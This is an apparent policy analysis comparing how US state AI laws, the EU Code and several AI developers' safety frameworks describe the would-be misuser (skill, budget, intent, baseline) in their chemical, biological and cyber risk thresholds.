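SB 53 partly defines the baseline but doesn't specify the misuser's intent, while the Code addresses intent but doesn't define the baseline. Neither specifies the misuser's training, budget or number of accomplices.

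### Cyberattacks that a person directs

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can cover a model that coaches someone through making a nerve agent. It covers a cyberattack only if the model carries out the attack itself, without meaningful human oversight, so coaching someone through shutting down a power grid falls outside the definition even if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

A criminal who asks a model for malicious code and then runs it is therefore outside the definition. The same is probably true of a gang that chooses the targets and approves each step while an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) does the technical work. The definition more plausibly covers someone who gives an agent a company's name, tells it to extract a ransom and leaves it to work on its own. Even then, a developer could argue that the instruction was a meaningful intervention. The statute doesn't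 define "meaningful" or "cyberattack".

Under this wording, the more closely an attacker supervises the model, the less likely the attack is to count. An amateur who can't follow what the agent is doing can hardly supervise it meaningfully, so the wording may cover some attacks by unskilled people but miss the same attacks by skilled people, who can supervise the agent.

SB 53's provision on models that evade control doesn't cover an agent that obeys a criminal, because that agent is still under its user's control. The law also has no catch-all for similar harms.

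The statute's definition covers only autonomous hacking, which is surprising given what legislators said they were worried about. The legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers, a phrase that easily covers a human hacker using a model. The Assembly committee wrote that models could lower technical barriers for attackers, including state-sponsored ones. Those concerns are close to the Code's entry on cyber offence. A developer can leave human-directed hacking out of the thresholds it describes to California, but it must still assess that risk in Europe if it has signed the Code.

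### Thresholds that the developer sets

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have thresholds for identifying whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set any. A developer's published framework must describe how it "approaches" several subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but a single level is also allowed.

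The statute doesn't specify a minimum score, a list of capabilities or an actor. The Assembly committee described this as deliberate, writing that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The committee's summary of the framework duty listed an explanation of whether risks arise "from misuse or model evasion", but the threshold clause doesn't require that explanation or a description of the misuser.

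Suppose one developer sets its threshold at a model that lets a novice make a known nerve agent, and another sets its threshold at a model that helps an expert design a new one. Both appear to comply with the text of the statute, because both have defined a threshold and can describe how they chose it.

A critic of the company that chose experts could argue that the thresholds are supposed to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and that this definition isn't limited to experts. If the company's model could coach beginners through making enough of a known agent to kill 60 people, it would have a dangerous capability that the threshold missed. The same argument applies to a company that considers only novices, because its threshold could miss dangerous help to experts.

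The argument shows that the threshold is poor, but it may not show a violation, because the duty is to describe an approach, and a company can accurately describe an inadequate one. The critic would do better to examine the company's statements about its results. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that tested only with novices would be exposed to a claim under this provision if it then announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk to anyone, but much less so if it reported the limits of its testing.

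Developers must also describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which could specify who the misuser is. If a standards body specified which misusers to test for, developers would have to explain what they did about it, but they wouldn't necessarily have to test for the same ones.

Developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that writes "novice" into a threshold is bound by that term even though the legislature did not choose it.

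### From SB 1047 to the three current statutes

California's SB 53 contains less about the people who might misuse a model than the bills that came before it did, and the amended version of New York's RAISE Act likewise contains less about them than the original.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Original RAISE Act (2025) | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Any help that materially enables the harm | Any help that materially enables the harm | "Expert-level" help |
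| Minimum casualties | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Cyberattack by a person using a model's help | Covered if the model gives "precise instructions" and the target is critical infrastructure | No separate entry | Not covered |
| Public information | Excluded if an "ordinary person" could reasonably get it | No exclusion | Excluded, with no mention of who could get it |
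| Older AI models as a public source | Allowed if too small for the bill to cover | No exclusion | Not allowed if they are foundation models |
| The person who inflicts the harm | Not described | An "intervening human actor" whose conduct is foreseeable | Not described |
| People who might break in | "Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" | "Sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" |

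The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the term "critical harm" for harms including the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that caused mass casualties, if a model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The bill did not require the help to be expert-level, so a model with a technician's competence could have counted if its help made enough difference.

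The cyber entry was broader than SB 53's because it covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure, but narrower because it excluded attacks on ordinary companies. A separate entry covered crimes that a model committed with "limited" human oversight, a looser condition than SB 53's "no meaningful" oversight. That entry also covered aiding and abetting, which normally involves someone else who commits the main crime. A final entry covered other harms of comparable severity, which might have included human-directed hacking.

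The California Legislature's earlier bill had an exclusion for public information, which applied to anything an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than a model the bill covered. The exclusion probably wouldn't have applied to an obscure paper that only a specialist could find, so a model that gave the paper to a beginner could still have been dangerous in the bill's sense. Legislators left the reference to an ordinary person out of SB 53.

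SB 1047's exclusion benefited developers by allowing a comparison with AI models too small for the bill to cover. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *my takes on sb 1047*, argued that these models already made nearly all available information accessible to ordinary people. On that view, the bill would have applied only if a large model did original intellectual work that was essential to the harm. This probably overstates how much small models could help a beginner in 2024, but the loophole would have grown as they improved. SB 53 closes it by leaving all foundation models out of the baseline.

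SB 1047's fullest description of a threat actor was in its security rules. It defined an "advanced persistent threat" as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several methods, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception, to establish itself inside an organisation's systems. Developers had to protect their models against unauthorised access and misuse, including by such adversaries. The equivalent rule in SB 53 requires a company to describe how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against "internal or external parties", a phrase that covers everyone without describing any particular kind of attacker.

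The bill would also have required developers in general terms to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that overlooked an obvious kind of misuser would have had trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care. Newsom's veto message didn't criticise this requirement or the descriptions of attackers. He objected mainly that the bill applied to the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

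The first version of New York's law followed much of SB 1047's approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered help with creating or using a CBRN weapon without distinguishing between levels of help, and it didn't exclude public information. A model that repeated a textbook could have been covered if it materially enabled the attack. The act covered crimes by the model itself only if there was "no meaningful human intervention", though, like SB 1047, it included aiding and abetting.

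The original RAISE Act was also the only one of these texts to deal directly with harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through better design, security or safety measures.

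This test depended on how predictable the misuser was, regardless of skill, so it might have led developers to focus on common misusers and neglect rare ones, such as the two chemists among a hundred students. "Probable" was also a strict standard. Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot tries to commit mass murder, so a developer could have argued that even an attack by a student was not a probable consequence of releasing the model.

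The act's wording on safety protocols partly balanced this. Developers had to describe protections against unauthorised access and misuse "including by sophisticated actors", and to test whether someone could misuse the model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The phrase about sophisticated actors appeared in a clause on cybersecurity, so it didn't clearly govern the choice of participants in a biological weapons test. Still, a developer that had considered only amateurs could not have completed the required description.

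Negotiations over the final law removed all of this wording. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that adopted much of California's law.

The result, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same exclusions as SB 53. Compared with the original act, it raises the standard of help to "expert-level" and lowers the casualty threshold. It keeps a clause that lets a developer assert that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, but the clause doesn't describe that person.

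New York's amended act differs from California's in two small ways that are relevant to who might misuse a model. It requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds, whereas California requires only a description. An official in New York could therefore more easily object to a threshold that refers only to "a user", although the act doesn't list which details it requires. New York's findings also leave out the malicious uses and malfunctions that California's equivalent sentence mentions after "catastrophic risks".

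Illinois made even fewer changes to California's wording than New York did. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modelled in significant part on California's and New York's, and the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's definition, exclusions and threshold clause. Like California's act, it uses "describes" without New York's "in detail". It has no findings between its title and its definitions, so developers there don't have even California's brief reference to malicious uses to guide them. In Congress, the Office of Representative Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) uses the same exclusion for public information, again without specifying who must be able to find it.

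## The actor tiers in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

California and EU laws let developers decide how skilled a misuser to plan for. In their voluntary frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI specify the misuser's level of training for chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind refers to the misuser's resources. For cyberattacks, the frameworks are much closer to the law, because OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds don't describe the misuser and Anthropic has no threshold.

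### Chemical and biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for these weapons. Their short names are CB-1 and CB-2, though the policy doesn't use those labels.

CB-1 covers non-novel weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

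CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a "well-resourced team" could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of "world-leading specialists". According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes, and there might be hundreds of such specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which applied in April, instead gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example.

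Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

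A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or it could be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets a Critical Capability Level and a lower Tracked Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The baseline for comparison excludes generative AI.

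Google DeepMind added the tracked level in April. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that the company updated that month, explains that the new level should help it notice less extreme risks sooner. The tracked level refers to the same actors and scenarios as the critical level, but requires only a "material risk" of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind therefore lowered the amount of damage needed to reach a threshold without adding another kind of misuser.

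### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks applies to a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws useful to attackers.

A model reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it could devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given "only a high level desired goal". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) repeats this definition. Neither document describes the person who would supply the goal. The framework comes closest in its description of the associated risk, which mentions catastrophe from "unilateral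 actors".

Leaving the actor out makes some sense at the Critical level, because the user's skill hardly matters if the model carries out the whole attack itself. Testers also don't need to recruit users to check whether a model can break into well-defended systems. SB 53's provision on autonomous cyberattacks takes a similar approach.

The omission matters more at the High level, which also covers help to human attackers. A small criminal gang might have too few skilled programmers, while a state agency might have plenty of programmers but too little time to examine every target. A model could remove one of these bottlenecks but not the other, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose bottlenecks count.

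Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies to a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. This threshold needs a specified attacker more than OpenAI's does, because an evaluator can't measure uplift without choosing one. The framework mentions "well-resourced state actors" next to this threshold, but only as people who might want to steal the model.

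Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but didn't set a threshold or name an actor. The current version has no cyber threshold either. Anthropic has signed the EU Code, which requires risk tiers for cyber offence, so it has to define those tiers in another document.

### The tiers and the laws side by side

The table compares each developer's thresholds and the two main legal texts on the six questions about an actor. "Blank" means the wording contains no answer to the question.

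| Tier or legal text | Skill | Money and equipment | Number of people | Intent | Baseline | Known or novel weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Blank | Individuals or groups | Blank | Blank | Known |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist | Millions of dollars | A team | Implied by "threat actors" | Best AI models of 2023 | Novel |
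| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Basic relevant technical background | Blank | Blank | Blank, though the stated risk is terrorism | Tools available in 2021 | Known |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Expert, or no human if the model works alone | Blank | One expert, on a literal reading | Blank | Blank in the tier, but 2021 tools in the general criteria | Novel, plus regulated agents if the model works alone |
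| OpenAI, High and Critical (cyber) | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank in the tiers, but 2021 tools in the general criteria | Either at High; new flaws or methods at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, critical and tracked levels (CBRN) | Blank | "Low to medium" | Blank | Implied by "threat actors" | No generative AI | Blank |
| Google DeepMind, critical level (cyber) | Blank | Blank | Blank | Implied by "threat actors" | No generative AI | Blank |
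| EU Code (CBRN and cyber) | Blank, but implies someone whom a barrier holds back | Blank | Blank | Malicious; CBRN accidents also count | Blank | Either |
| SB 53 (help with weapons) | Blank for the user; the help must be "expert-level" | Blank | Blank | Blank | Public information, excluding other foundation models | Either |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks add the most to the law's descriptions in the skill column. Their lower tiers are worded almost identically, but OpenAI's requires a "relevant" background. A civil engineer's STEM degree fits Anthropic's example, but the engineer would normally lack the relevant background to count as a novice under OpenAI's definition when the task is growing bacteria.

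The difference could affect whom a company recruits for a human uplift study. Anthropic's wording would allow a group of mostly engineers and programmers, who would probably do worse with the model than biology graduates. The company could then conclude that its model was below the threshold when a study of biology graduates would have shown it was above. CB-1 is better read as requiring only that the model help some substantial group of graduates, since biology graduates also have basic technical backgrounds.

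In practice, OpenAI narrows "relevant" further. It prioritizes biological evaluations and also uses them as indicators for chemical threats, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe. Its tests might therefore underestimate how much a model that is unusually good at chemistry could help a chemistry graduate.

Describing actors by their skill also leaves a gap between the tiers. Suppose a model could show an experienced chemist how to make a known nerve agent in much larger quantities, but only in terms that an experienced chemist could follow. CB-1 covers known weapons, but it describes people with basic backgrounds. CB-2 covers more capable people, but only when they make novel weapons. OpenAI's tiers have the same gap, because High refers to novices and the human route to Critical requires a novel threat. CB-1 could arguably include an experienced chemist, who has at least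 a basic background, but it would be odd to call that person a "novice".

Both laws could cover the chemist. The Code's entry includes significant increases in the potential impact of an attack, and SB 53 covers expert-level help regardless of who receives it, if the other parts of its definition apply. Google DeepMind's threshold could also apply, since it doesn't mention skill. A developer's threshold can therefore be narrower than the law when it describes the actor in more detail.

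The documents also differ on whether they cover state weapons programmes. The Code's wording on increased impact can cover them, and SB 53 exempts only lawful activity by the US federal government. Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" would exclude a large national programme. Anthropic's CB-2 team could belong to a small state programme, but the company explains in a footnote that it is focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". Its table mentions users backed by "top-tier states" only in its recommendations for models that can automate research.

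The EU Code is more specific about intent than the developers' thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold would apply if a model enabled a novice to create the threat, whether the novice wanted to kill people or was just curious. This difference probably matters little in testing, because researchers can't recruit terrorists and have to use volunteers with similar training.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks also have no nuclear or radiological tier, though both laws cover these weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy did include them. OpenAI lists them as a subject for research and plans to consult the US government because much of the information is classified.

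### Disagreements over money, baseline and novelty

OpenAI's tiers don't mention the misuser's budget. Its High threshold doesn't distinguish a novice with a rented laboratory from a novice with a kitchen, even though the first could do much more with the same advice. CB-1 doesn't mention budget either, but CB-2 gives a figure of millions of dollars.

Google DeepMind bases its CBRN tiers on resources but doesn't give a range, and the framework's glossary has no entry for "low to medium resourced". The only hint is in the explanation of the recommended security level, which says these actors are unlikely to pose a threat of model theft at the level of "OC3 groups". OC3 is one of the classes that RAND, a research organisation, uses to sort attackers by their capacity for cyber operations. This gives little indication of the actors' laboratory resources, because an amateur biologist and a wealthy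 cult might both be poor hackers.

The companies may use different labels for the same people. Anthropic would call a group with $5 million and several recent PhDs "well-resourced", but Google DeepMind could reasonably call it "medium resourced", since governments can spend far more.

The frameworks also use different baselines. OpenAI's dates from 2021, before the first popular chatbots. Google DeepMind's has no date, so its comparison group could use laboratory equipment and scientific papers that appeared after 2021. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 includes the AI models of 2023, while CB-1 has no stated baseline.

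The choice of baseline can make a large difference. In an invented example, a team has one chance in 1,000 of making a novel agent with the tools of 2021, one in 100 with the best models of 2023, and one in 50 with a new model. The new model makes success 20 times as likely on OpenAI's baseline, but only twice as likely on Anthropic's. If non-AI tools haven't improved since 2021, success is also 20 times as likely on Google DeepMind's baseline.

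All three stated baselines exclude last year's model, so a developer can't keep each new release below the threshold by pointing out that it is only slightly better than the one before. This is an advantage over the Code, which doesn't specify a baseline. SB 53's baseline is similar in this respect.

OpenAI's baseline would be difficult to reproduce in an experiment. Researchers could stop a comparison group from using chatbots, but recreating the internet and laboratory supplies of 2021 would be much harder. Google DeepMind's baseline is more practical, though researchers would have to block AI-generated answers in search engines.

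However, Google DeepMind may consider what other publicly available models can do when it decides whether to release its own. Its framework gives the example that a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. A model could therefore reach the critical level when compared with a baseline without AI, but still be acceptable for release partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous.

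Anthropic also allows this kind of argument, with conditions. If the argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead while risk across the industry is high, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report containing it. The company also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI both pair less skilled people with known weapons and more skilled people with novel ones, but they differ on how dangerous a novel weapon must be. Anthropic compares it to COVID-19, which killed millions. OpenAI gives the example of a new biological agent comparable to those in "Class A", the highest-priority group on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list of potential bioterrorism agents.

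A new nerve agent that could kill 5,000 people would fall short of CB-2, and CB-1, according to its heading, covers only non-novel weapons. The agent could count as "highly dangerous" under OpenAI's framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would easily exceed SB 53's casualty threshold. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention novelty, so whether the agent qualified would depend on whether 5,000 deaths counted as "severe" harm, a term that its glossary also leaves undefined.

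The companies acknowledge using their own definitions of catastrophe. Anthropic uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### How precise the developers' own words are

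The developers' tiers, like the statutes' "materially contribute", rely on undefined terms. CB-1 depends on whether a model can "significantly help". The student in the earlier hypothetical became 20 times as likely to succeed with the model's help, but would still fail 98 times out of 100. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the size of the improvement or the final chance of success matters more, and without a baseline for CB-1, even the size of the improvement is open to dispute.

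CB-1 also refers to making or obtaining weapons "and" deploying them, so on a strict reading it would not cover a model that taught a graduate to make a nerve agent but couldn't help release it. The Code covers help at any stage, and SB 53 covers help with either making or releasing a weapon. A looser reading of CB-1 fits its purpose better. Under that reading, help with one difficult stage is enough if the graduate can manage the others.

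OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is clearer about what the help is compared with. "Counterfactual" means the help must make a difference compared with what would have happened without the model, and OpenAI specifies the tools available in that comparison. But "meaningful" is no more exact than "significantly". The assistance must also enable novices to create a threat, which sounds stricter than helping them, since somebody could argue that a model hasn't enabled a student who still nearly always fails.

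On a strict reading, OpenAI's High threshold also wouldn't cover a model that helped a novice steal a known pathogen from a laboratory or spread one more effectively, because the threshold says "create". The Code's entry covers both kinds of help.

Google DeepMind's critical level for CBRN has no adjective before "uplift", so in theory any amount might be enough. The limit comes from the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could mean either that the attack must be severe or that the increase in expected harm must be. Suppose a model raised the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The attack would be severe, but the expected number of deaths would rise by only one, so the model would reach the threshold under the first reading but not the second.

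The "reference scenarios" in the same threshold could specify who the actor is, but the framework doesn't describe them, so it leaves the question as open as the law does. Google DeepMind develops the scenarios itself, just as a signatory writes its own under the Code.

CB-2 is the most precise tier. Its description includes examples of the team's budget and education, and a test of whether the team could do without a specialist it would otherwise need. It still doesn't specify how likely the team must be to succeed, so it's unclear whether a model that gave the team a five per cent chance would count.

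CB-2 describes both the person whom the model replaces, one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the team that receives the help. The phrase "expert-level assistance" in California's SB 53 gives no such detail about either.

Even with more precise wording, the frameworks wouldn't specify which test results put a model over a threshold. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations it will use to decide this. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework doesn't discuss the details of its capability evaluations either. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version of that framework, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

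Companies have a reasonable argument for not specifying their tests. Anthropic removed some specific testing rules from its policy in 2024 after finding that such methods could become outdated as research advanced. The argument is weaker for describing the actor vaguely, because Google DeepMind could state what "low to medium resourced" means in dollars without committing itself to any particular test.

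## How compliance documents connect legal wording to developers' tiers

A compliance document has to use both the laws' terms, such as "malicious actors" or "expert-level assistance", and those of the developer's thresholds, which refer to novices or people with few resources. A developer can repeat the legal phrase without adding anything, attach it to an existing tier, or write a new description of who might misuse the model. OpenAI mostly attached the legal phrases to its existing tiers, but it also added two words about who might carry out a cyberattack.

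### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the document "applies relevant parts" of the approach in its older Preparedness Framework.

The cyber and CBRN entries in OpenAI's document repeat the Code's phrases about lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing the potential impact. But OpenAI introduces these two effects with "such as by", which makes them examples, while the Code uses "This includes", which sets a minimum under the Code's glossary. A company can't narrow the Code by paraphrasing it, so the change probably has no legal effect, but someone reading only OpenAI's version wouldn't know that a signatory has to consider both effects.

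OpenAI's definition of systemic risk shortens SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It includes more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, while the statute also covers serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 500 people and killed nobody would meet the statute's casualty test but not OpenAI's version, though it might still count as "severe harm", the broader term in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's document doesn't use the phrase "expert-level assistance".

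OpenAI connects the legal wording to its tiers in one sentence, where it states that it estimates risks, "where appropriate and practicable", with tiers that describe "things an AI system might be able to help someone do" or might do on its own. OpenAI writes "someone" where the law has a malicious actor, and each tier then specifies who that is.

| Tier | Who receives the help | Baseline in the tier | Where the wording comes from |
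|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, Tier 1 | Experts, or anyone who gains very little | Public information or search engines | New |
| CBRN, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | The High threshold |
| CBRN, Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Blank | The Critical threshold |
| Cyber, Tier 1 | Blank | Publicly available resources | New |
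| Cyber, Tier 2 | "Small organizations" | Blank | The High threshold, with the actor added |
| Cyber, Tier 3 | Blank | Blank | The Critical threshold |

OpenAI's compliance document copies its second and third tiers almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework and adds a new tier below them. The new CBRN tier matters most for trained misusers because it covers a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", which puts some help to experts in OpenAI's lowest category. The document doesn't specify which safeguards go with which tier, but Tier 2 repeats the threshold at which OpenAI's stronger safeguards begin, so Tier 1 presumably needs only the ordinary ones.

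This is hard to reconcile with the Code, whose phrase about barriers covers any malicious actor, however well trained. OpenAI could reply that Tier 1 covers small reductions in barriers, while the Code covers significant ones. But then the new tier wouldn't close the gap in the Preparedness Framework, because still no tier would cover a model that gives an experienced chemist significant help with a known nerve agent.

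Tier 2 is a better match for SB 53. One of the tier's examples is information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet. In this example, the model replaces the expert and helps a novice. That is also the more natural reading of SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance", so OpenAI's tier would cover much of what the California legislature was worried about, even though the document never uses that phrase.

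The baselines are less consistent. Tier 1 describes a model with a minimal advantage over today's search engines, while Tier 2 compares a model with what was available in 2021. Suppose AI-written answers in search engines already take a novice most of the way to making a known toxin, and a new model adds little to them. The model fits Tier 1, but it could also fit Tier 2 because it is far more helpful than anything available in 2021. OpenAI would presumably use the higher tier, but the document has no rule for such cases.

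OpenAI also lowered the scale of harm without adjusting the tiers. It wrote the original thresholds for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A new poison that could kill 60 people would meet the Frontier Governance Framework's definition of a catastrophe, but it probably wouldn't count as "highly dangerous" in Tier 3, where OpenAI's example is an agent comparable to the worst on the US government's list.

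The CBRN tiers above the first cover only biological and chemical threats, although the entry they are supposed to implement also covers radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary nuclear information is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. These reasons are reasonable for a nuclear bomb but weaker for a radiological weapon, which can spread radioactive material that isn't fissile.

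OpenAI made a more useful addition for cyberattacks. The High threshold in its Preparedness Framework refers to removing bottlenecks but doesn't specify whose. Tier 2 does, because the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI doesn't define "small organizations", which could mean an amateur gang of five or an elite team of 40. The addition therefore gives a rough idea of the number of attackers but not of their skill, which would greatly affect the kind of help they need.

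The tiers are also less measurable than OpenAI's description of them suggests. OpenAI writes that its CBRN system "quantifies model capabilities", but no tier contains a number that separates it from the next. OpenAI sets score levels in advance for the tests it uses as proxies, but doesn't publish them in the document. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable".

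The document also does not explain why novices and small organisations are the right people to plan for. The Code requires signatories to justify how they use their tiers, and OpenAI may have done so in the version it gives the AI Office. In California, this document is the framework itself, so no other version could contain a justification, but SB 53 requires only a description.

### How other developers make the connection

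xAI repeats the legal wording without attaching an actor to a threshold. In its framework for SB 53, xAI (2025) quoted the main paragraph of the statute's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote, without the exclusions that follow it, and warned that models could lower the barrier to entry for "bad actors". It didn't describe those actors. Its numerical threshold for misuse was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, on a test that it had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

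xAI's test measures how often a model answers restricted queries, which shows how well its safeguards work. SB 53 requires thresholds that identify whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but a very capable model with good filters would pass xAI's test. The answer rate also doesn't account for who receives the answer. If the model answers one restricted query in 30, that answer counts the same for every user, even though it might be useless to a student and very useful to a chemist.

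For cyberattacks, xAI relied on outside assessments that its models "remain below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional", and concluded that its basic policy of refusing criminal requests was enough. But a model can be worse than a professional and still much better than an amateur working alone, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the models lower barriers to entry.

xAI's exception for public information is narrower than SB 53's exclusion. xAI allows its models to answer dangerous requests if the information is "readily and easily available", for example through an internet search. SB 53's exclusion has no such condition, so an obscure paper that only a specialist could find might fall within it but outside xAI's exception.

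Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced "bad actors" with the Code's "malicious actors". The new framework also describes cyberattackers more fully. It includes both reduced barriers for "less sophisticated actors" and faster operations for well-resourced ones, including advanced persistent threat groups. This description covers both parts of the Code's cyber entry and gives a better account of who might benefit than OpenAI's tiers do.

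However, xAI doesn't connect these people to a threshold. The framework drops the earlier figure of 1 in 20 and doesn't replace it. xAI writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but doesn't set any out. The same words appear in OpenAI's document from a month earlier, which sets out its tiers on the next page. xAI may have tiers in a version for the AI Office, but outside readers can't tell whether they exist or which actors they cover.

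Meta, by contrast, describes the actor in its threat scenarios rather than its thresholds. It hasn't signed the Code, so SB 53 is the more relevant law. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, covers "both state and non-state actors" in the scenarios that involve people, and distinguishes between those with high and low skill. The threshold depends on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could lead to a catastrophe.

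Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* applies the same rule to a particular model. A model reaches the "high risk" threshold if it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, so helping one kind of actor is enough. Meta's method can avoid the gap that OpenAI leaves for the experienced chemist if one of the scenarios covers such a person. "Substantially" is arguably more demanding than SB 53's "materially", so a model that made a real but modest difference might count under the statute but not under Meta's threshold.

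Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. It was the first major AI company to publish a compliance plan for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says this plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

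The compliance framework has its own tiers, which cover chemical and biological threats as well as the cyber, nuclear and radiological threats for which the voluntary policy has no threshold. The framework, rather than the voluntary policy's CB-1 and CB-2, is therefore the document to use when judging Anthropic's response to California's law. Anthropic's announcement can't replace the framework because it doesn't identify the misusers in the compliance tiers.

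METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, surveys the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. None of these three appears to have published a separate compliance document. SB 53 doesn't require one, since a developer can use an existing framework if it covers what the statute lists.

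The reader then has to connect the legal wording to the developers' tiers. Google DeepMind defines misuse as "threat actors using critical capabilities" of its models to cause harm, which is about as broad as the Code's wording. Its CBRN tiers narrow this to actors with low to medium resources.

The least common method is to write a new definition of the actor. Neither OpenAI nor xAI wrote a full one in response to the legal texts. OpenAI came closest with "small organizations", but the term doesn't specify the attackers' skill, money or intent.

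### METR's example framework

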